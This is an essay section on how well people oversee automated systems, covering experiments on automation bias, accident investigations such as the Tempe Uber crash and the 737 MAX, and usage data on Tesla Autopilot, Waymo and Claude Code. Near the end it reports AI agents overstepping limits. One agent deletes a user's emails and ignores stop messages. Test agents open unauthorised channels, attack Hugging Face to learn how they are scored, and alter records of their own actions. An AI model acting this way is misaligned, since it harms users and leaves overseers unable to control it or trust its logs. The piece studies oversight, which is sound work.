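People and machines can also do better together than either does alone, but on average they don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when they were worse. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and people using the AI with 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the combination 69 per cent.

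This pattern fits the earlier calculations. Someone who knows birds can usually tell when the AI is wrong, but someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has no good way to choose which of the AI's answers to reject. Green's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic as a claim about every reviewer, but it is sound as a claim about the burden of proof. The bird experts and the hotline staff had knowledge that a policy cannot give people by requiring them to approve each decision.

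### Remedies tested in experiments

The most common proposal is to explain the machine's reasoning. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had explanations, which showed that the generic AI gave men and Germans better grades, but they followed it as often as the fair one. Explanations can show how a machine reached its answer without giving people the independent knowledge to judge whether the answer is right.

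Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that prompted people to think for themselves by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. Forming an independent judgement on every case uses up much of the time that the machine was meant to save. Zerilli and colleagues remark that telling people to use an algorithm only to check their own judgement comes close to telling them not to use it.

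The evidence for warnings is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a trial of whether people pick up a biased AI's errors. Overall, warnings made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias. Afterwards, 93 per cent of those who had a warning said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82 per cent of the others, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ detectably. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) found that people selecting job candidates from an AI's ranking chose better when they looked at more information. Reminding them of their responsibility, or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings, did not change that relationship.

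Holding people accountable may help more than a reminder does. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey consider this evidence inconclusive and warn that adding a second reviewer may not help, because people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort.

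A more direct way to keep reviewers alert is to occasionally plant a known error and check whether they catch it. Zerilli and colleagues think this is promising because it secretly makes a reliable tool less reliable, but they call for more research. The coding experiment offers an indirect test, since its visible failures could also have kept participants alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between.

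If that difference is real, a planted error keeps people alert only briefly, so an organisation would have to plant many of them. Each one takes the reviewer's time, and the organisation must remove any that the reviewer misses. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Across the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40 per cent of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

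The effect of feedback on real performance may last longer. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks exposed the defect more often and they were better at recognising it, although they checked no more often than before. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because every participant received the feedback. To give such feedback at work, an organisation has to find out which of its reviewers' decisions were wrong, and this is difficult when nobody noticed the error the first time.

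## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators have to reconstruct events from recorded data, wreckage and interviews, whereas experimenters decide in advance when a machine will fail. But the danger investigators study was real, and the operators were not expecting a test. The operators in the cases below range from a driver who was not watching the road to airline pilots who struggled to control their aircraft until it crashed.

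### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with one operator on board to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

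| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
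| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but each time the software relabelled her, it erased the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her either as stationary or as something travelling along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to look out for people crossing this way.

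Uber had built in the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no signal that it had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

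Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit, 1.2 seconds of braking would have slowed the car by only about another 13 km/h, which might have made the impact less severe. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most drivers, since urgent takeovers in simulators take 2.25 seconds on average. The larger failure was in the preceding four seconds, when the software had detected Herzberg but did not predict that she would walk in front of the car.

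The operator also clearly failed to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules, and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her.

An attentive operator could probably have saved Herzberg. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who began braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That is slightly less time than people take on average in an urgent takeover, but the car could have missed her without stopping. Volvo, which made the car, simulated the crash with its factory-fitted emergency braking starting 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations because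 slowing down gave her time to walk clear. A driver who braked as hard at the same moment would probably have had a similar chance of missing her. Uber's system switched the Volvo braking off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

The operator had also shown that she could take over when prompted. Nineteen minutes before the crash, an alert told her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, she had to notice the problem herself, but she was not watching the road.

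Uber had made such inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing its operators, although it had already caught eighteen operators breaking its phone rules. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged the operator. She had a real chance to prevent the death and gave it up by watching her phone, so her case is not a clear example of the control paradox.

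### Patriot missile batteries in Iraq

Operators who are paying attention can still fail if their equipment misleads them. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and uses software to classify them. Depending on its mode, it waits for its crew to fire or fires by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

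The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the communications link that would have shown it more of the air traffic. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

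The crew had a minute, much longer than the operator in Tempe had, but they could not look outside and see that the target was a Tornado. The label and the missing reply both pointed to an enemy missile. Holding fire might well have worked, since the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the label had been right, the crew could have died waiting. People in that position need strong evidence before they reject a machine's warning. There was some evidence against this one, because anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft and Iraq's air force was not flying, but its importance was harder to see on the fourth day of the war than it is now.

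In the second incident, the crew formally controlled firing but may not have realised that they were making the decision to fire. By later accounts, batteries had kept their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When a ballistic missile appeared to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The order sounded like preparation, but it removed the last human check because the system was in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although there was no ballistic missile.

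*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the Patriot to illustrate errors of commission. It contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, and describes the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. The Navy's approach has risks too. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

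In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examine both kinds of failure and conclude that operators of air defence systems are unintentionally "set up to fail". They argue that operators must understand the situation and how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and must be able to scrutinise the system's decisions. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had little chance to do any of these things. More time would have helped only if it had brought new information, such as a change in the aircraft's path or a message from another unit.

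### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. According to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019), Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high. It did this by trimming the aircraft, which means moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to go up or down without the pilot holding the control column. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport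 accident investigator, KNKT, found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty on the Lion Air aircraft. Boeing had not told pilots about the system.

Pilots could stop MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches on the control column, but it started again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they let go. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard on the column also stopped automatic nose-down trim, but it did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than twenty times, stopping it for only a few seconds each time. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim corrections became progressively smaller. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards.

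Two cut-out switches between the pilots provided such an override by disconnecting the electric trim motor. Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure like any other runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that they would recognise unwanted trim and begin to correct it within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The Lion Air pilots also had to deal with a false stall warning, which shook the control column, and with unreliable speed and altitude readings. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, so the failure did not look much like the continuous runaway in the procedure. Euronews (2019) reports that investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such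 a malfunction.

The Ethiopian crew knew about the cut-out switches because Boeing had drawn attention to the procedure after the first crash. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report describes what happened after MCAS first activated. A lower stabiliser reading means more nose-down trim.

| Time since MCAS first activated | Event | Stabiliser reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
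| 12 seconds | Crew trim nose-up electrically | 2.4 |
| 20 seconds | MCAS trims nose-down again | 0.4 |
| 28 seconds | Crew trim nose-up for longer | 2.3 |
| 35 seconds | First officer calls for the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 1 minute 54 seconds | First officer reports that trimming by hand is not working | About 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | Crew make two brief electric inputs | 2.3 |
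| 3 minutes 20 seconds | MCAS trims nose-down again | 1.0 |
| About 3 minutes 43 seconds | Recording ends | |

The crew first corrected the trim after twelve seconds, three times as long as Boeing had assumed. They then found the right procedure within 35 seconds, which seems quick for people dealing with several alarms. But the cut-out switches disabled the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, and the stabiliser was still far below its original position. The crew could then move it only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn.

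The electric inputs after three minutes indicate that the crew had switched the motor back on, presumably because they could not raise the nose without it. This also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again. The crew would have had a better chance if they had used the electric trim to restore the stabiliser fully before switching the motor off, and had reduced power instead of leaving the engines at take-off power. Even so, the procedure worked reliably only if the pilots carried out its steps in the right order before the aircraft gained too much speed. Boeing later redesigned the MCAS software.

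The night before the Lion Air crash, different pilots recovered from the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely at their destination. However, their entry in the maintenance record was incomplete, and KNKT found that the fault remained uncorrected. The next crew took off without an adequate warning.

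### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth also pitched nose-down because of false data about its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The crew landed it safely. The Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), describes the sequence of events.

| Time since the first false data | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Autopilot disconnects; captain flies by hand |
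| 2 minutes 1 second | Aircraft pitches down and loses 690 feet in 23 seconds |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Aircraft pitches down again and loses 400 feet in 15 seconds |
| 14 minutes | Crew declare a distress emergency |
| About 52 minutes | Aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The A330 had three units measuring its angle of attack, so one faulty unit should not have mattered. If one of the main readings suddenly differed from the others, the flight computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next reading without comparing it with the others. Shortly before the first pitch-down, one unit produced two false spikes, and the second was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged this false reading of about 50 degrees with a correct one of about 2 degrees, and commanded the nose down as if the true angle were 26 degrees.

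The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once. Airbus simulations indicate that this had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first event and 2.8 seconds in the second. He could not override the pitch-down command, which the computers stopped when their calculated angle fell back below the threshold. He then regained control and returned the aircraft to its assigned altitude. After the second event, the computers switched to a mode that lacked one of the two functions responsible for the first pitch-down.

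The crew recovered without knowing what was wrong. They could not silence the stall and overspeed warnings, and nothing they did cleared the stream of fault messages. The captain noticed that his display was unreliable and used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. He had more than 13,000 hours of flying experience, but when the nose dropped unexpectedly, he first did what any pilot would know to do and pulled back. The 737 MAX pilots also pulled back, but that could not stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

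The crew had time to respond because losing 690 feet is not dangerous at 37,000 feet. The ATSB judged that a much worse outcome would have been very unlikely even if the same fault had occurred near the ground. One of the two functions that pushed the nose down did not operate at landing speeds, and the other could not have responded to such brief spikes below 500 feet. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. The designers had limited how much harm a false command could do, even though they had not foreseen this fault.

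The recovery also came too late for many of the people on board. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, and at least 119 people were injured, twelve of them seriously. The captain could recover the aircraft but could not prevent these injuries, because the sidestick had no effect during the worst of the movement. For the 60 or more people who were seated with their belts unfastened, wearing them would have been better protection than an override.

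### Why one crew recovered

| Case | Time | Information | Power | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator | Pedestrian visible, but no useful alert | Brakes and steering worked | Trained, but not watching |
| Patriot and Tornado | About a minute | False label and no friendly reply | Crew could hold fire | Little training in spotting false alarms |
| Lion Air 610 | Several minutes, in short intervals | Crew did not know about MCAS | Trim switches worked briefly; cut-out switches would have lasted | No training for this failure |
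| Ethiopian 302 | Less than four minutes | Crew knew about the cut-out switches | Cut-out also removed electric trim | Found the procedure, but left power high |
| Qantas 72 | Ample height for recovery | Conflicting warnings, but some reliable instruments | Sidestick worked again after 2 to 3 seconds | Experienced crew and a familiar response |

In every case, the operators had a control that had some effect. The Qantas crew succeeded because an obvious, well-practised action worked as soon as the false command ended, and they did not have to find the fault first. The Lion Air pilots had to work out that they were fighting a system they had never heard of, and then switch it off. Sterz and colleagues' conditions partly explain this difference, since the Lion Air pilots had some causal power but lacked the knowledge to use it well.

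The behaviour of the machines mattered at least as much. Each false command on the Qantas flight was brief, and the computers limited its size. MCAS kept adding nose-down trim for as long as the faulty sensor gave a high reading. Extra time to diagnose the problem was therefore much less useful, because the aircraft became harder to recover in the meantime.

Time alone is a poor guide to whether an override will work. The Patriot crew had about a minute and made the wrong decision, while an attentive operator in Tempe might have prevented a death in under three seconds. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any response to it to help. When there is time to act, the outcome depends on what the operator can learn in that time and whether the action they know how to take will work.

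### Successful overrides and hindsight

We cannot estimate how often overrides succeed from these cases, because investigations usually begin after harm has occurred. The Qantas event counted as an accident under Australian law because some of the injuries were serious. The same unit on the same aircraft had failed in a similar way in 2006, setting off false stall warnings for half an hour, but the aircraft's path did not change and nobody reported any harm. That earlier failure appears in a major accident report because of the Qantas event two years later.

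Some overrides appear in the records as failures. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In one, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car. The override may have prevented a head-on collision, but it counts as a crash. If the operator had avoided the oncoming vehicle without hitting anything, the event would not be on the list.

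Hindsight is harder to correct for. Four days after the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing in for Herzberg and saw her from 194 metres away, but the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew there would be a pedestrian. The NTSB made a fairer estimate by assuming that even an attentive driver might not have looked towards Herzberg until the car had left the curve. The Ethiopian timeline similarly makes it easy to see that the crew should have restored the trim before using the cut-out switches, because it leaves out the noise, the shaking control column and everything else they had to consider.

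Comparing operators who faced the same problem is a better test than asking what a perfect operator would have done. The Lion Air crew that flew the night before the crash showed that pilots could survive an MCAS failure, but they had a third person who was free to watch and think. One success and two crashes are far too few to estimate a success rate.

Claims about what would have happened often depend on simulations by companies with an interest in the answer. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking for the Tempe investigation and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

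## What records of everyday use show

Accident investigations examine single events in depth, while regulators, companies and journalists have gathered figures on large numbers of drivers, reviewers and software users. Many of these figures come from organisations with a stake in the results, and most leave out information needed to judge the operators.

### Crashes with Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot is Tesla's partial driving automation. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the regulator NHTSA, reviews 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people.

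For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Drivers in simulators take over in 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations, so a lack of time probably explains few of the crashes in the first two rows. Yet in 135 crashes with usable data, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all.

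NHTSA concludes that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, although they had satisfied Tesla's own checks on their attention. Some may have been looking elsewhere. Others may have seen the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it, as drivers did in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment. These two problems need different remedies, but investigators cannot distinguish them using pedal and steering data.

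Autopilot sometimes disengaged too late for the handover to serve as a warning. When NHTSA widened the investigation in 2022, it reported that in sixteen crashes involving emergency and road maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average. A count that included only cars with Autopilot still on at impact would therefore miss some of these crashes.

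In another 111 crashes, the driver seems to have overridden the car by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Most of the drivers probably did not know that they had to steer. The traded steering in the Delft simulator had the opposite weakness, because the automation could take back the wheel when the driver did not intend it to. NHTSA found that competing systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which may discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

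Like accident investigations, the review leaves out drivers who braked in time. To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many hazards Autopilot missed and how many of those the driver dealt with. The count of crashes is also incomplete because, in most cases, Tesla receives crash data automatically only when an airbag or a similar device fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18 per cent of police-reported crashes.

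In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot because the system's controls might not keep drivers attentive enough. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot the following April, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It then opened another into whether the recall had solved the problem, because cars with the updated software had also crashed.

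### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver on board, but people in a distant office can help it. Waymo (2026) reported that in February about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

According to a company letter quoted by Futurism, these remote assistants respond to requests from the car with advice that the driving system "can decide to use or reject". They do not steer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. An ordinary assistant therefore cannot override the car by stopping it or replacing its decision. This arrangement also does little about misjudgments the car fails to detect, because nothing would prompt the car to request help.

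On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes request an assistant's confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that the assistants fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. The workload calculation predicts that a fleet with enough assistants for a normal day will jam in this kind of surge.

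*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a similar number as a count of cars, though one car can stop several times. Video from the city showed fire engines and buses stuck behind robotaxis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told state regulators in January that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

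The emergency services could intervene by telephoning Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and KQED reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on the hotline, so the backup failed at the same time as the system it was supposed to back up.

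Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stopping to wait for advice is reasonable for one car that can't work out how to proceed, and it protects the passengers, but hundreds of cars stopping at junctions during an emergency endanger other people.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This leaves more of the decisions to the cars. Whether that is wise depends on how often assistants disagreed with what the car was about to do. If they nearly always agreed, the confirmations mainly caused delay, but if they stopped one car in fifty from pulling out in front of a lorry, removing them is risky. Waymo's account does not include this figure, the number of requests or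 the time taken to answer them.

Other companies' practices are also hard to compare. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven operators about their remote assistance, including how often humans intervene. In their responses, network delays varied and each company seemed to decide for itself how much delay was dangerous, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

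### Reviewers in offices

One of the few published override rates in public administration comes from a Polish program for sorting unemployed people. From 2014 it placed each person in one of three groups, which determined the help that person could receive, and employment office staff could change the result. *AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) reports that staff questioned fewer than one in a hundred of the program's decisions, and attributes this to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The rate does not measure how many people the program had put in the wrong group.

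In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests because the treatment was not on a list of those accepted for the diagnosis, and the doctors could sign off the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

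Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. If the software applied its list correctly, reading each file might have changed few results, and the doctor's signature added almost nothing. The doctor was also the person who could have noticed if the list missed legitimate reasons for a treatment, but didn't have time to check. Lenders rarely publish comparable figures for credit decisions, so we know more about how loan officers behave in experiments than at work.

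### Military targeting and intelligence

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas. The magazine reported that early in the war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Its original report, published in April 2024, was based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. According to that report, personnel typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

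Israel's military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that its databases were only tools to help analysts, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. If 10 per cent were wrong, 18 of them would be misidentified people, and checking that each target was a man would not save most of them. But these calculations are based on what a few officers told journalists, and we cannot tell how typical their experience was. Records of how long each approval took, what evidence the officer opened and how many targets the officer rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

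In another case, officials did stop an operation. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report wrongly said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to the passages of the article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air before officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

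The account comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody has reported whether the analyst had any evidence against the chatbot's answer. The officials further up the chain seem not to have known at first that a chatbot had contributed to the report, so they could not oversee its use or allow for the kinds of mistake that chatbots make.

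People some distance from the machine successfully overrode it by calling off the operation. They had the authority to stop, stopping was safe, and they had just enough time. The public account does not explain what made them check, so we cannot tell whether the military has a reliable safeguard or was lucky.

### Approving and interrupting software agents

Software companies can measure their users' overrides much more precisely than armies or insurers do. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

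Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The figure for plans shows at least that users are able and willing to refuse. They may reject a plan just because they prefer a different one. But a plan is also something they can understand and have an opinion about, while a routine command is harder to care about after dozens of similar requests.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with that check, so it had a reason to want manual approval to look weak. The testers were also not risking their own files. However, their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a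 session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests, which is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking users for confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

The company found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

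Users can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people shift from the first method to the second as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted also rose, from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

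Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching, which is plausible, though not every interruption is a correction. In about a third of interruptions, users gave the agent a correction or technical context it lacked. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident or skilled from the start. The data cover one company's product, used overwhelmingly for programming, and a model classified the reasons for interrupting.

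In the same study, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible across the wider range of agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. If that figure is accurate, someone who fails to stop an agent can usually still repair the result, although one irreversible action can matter more than thousands of reversible ones.

Interrupting also requires a control that works from wherever the user is. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who led work on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how an agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting emails from Yue's inbox despite an instruction to ask before acting. Yue sent it messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down. Yue had noticed and understood the problem at once, but the agent could fail to follow a typed message, and the control that did work was out of reach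 while the emails were being deleted.

### More agents than anyone can watch

Supervising one agent is easier than what OpenAI faced in July 2026, after it had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 had discovered a way to communicate. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

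Nobody could have supervised the agents' exchange by reading it as it happened. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and someone reading one every ten seconds, day and night, would have needed eight days. The reader would also often not have understood them, because METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

Reviewing the records afterwards was not much easier. METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and thoughts, often millions of words or word fragments long. Its three investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents. These wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. They ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled its investigators. Some of the agents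 under investigation had also tampered with small parts of the records of their own actions.

OpenAI presumably had the power to shut its agents down throughout, but it lacked a reason to. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, note that OpenAI dates the agents' first unauthorised channels to May. OpenAI noticed them only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had causal power without epistemic access for about two months.

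### What a low override rate can mean

Operators may rarely override a system because it is very good, because they approve whatever it produces, or because they see its errors but can't do anything about them. The override rate can be the same in all three cases. In this invented example, three offices each review 1,000 automated decisions and correctly overturn 30.

| | Good system | Passive reviewers | Powerless reviewers |
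|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 32 | 150 | 150 |
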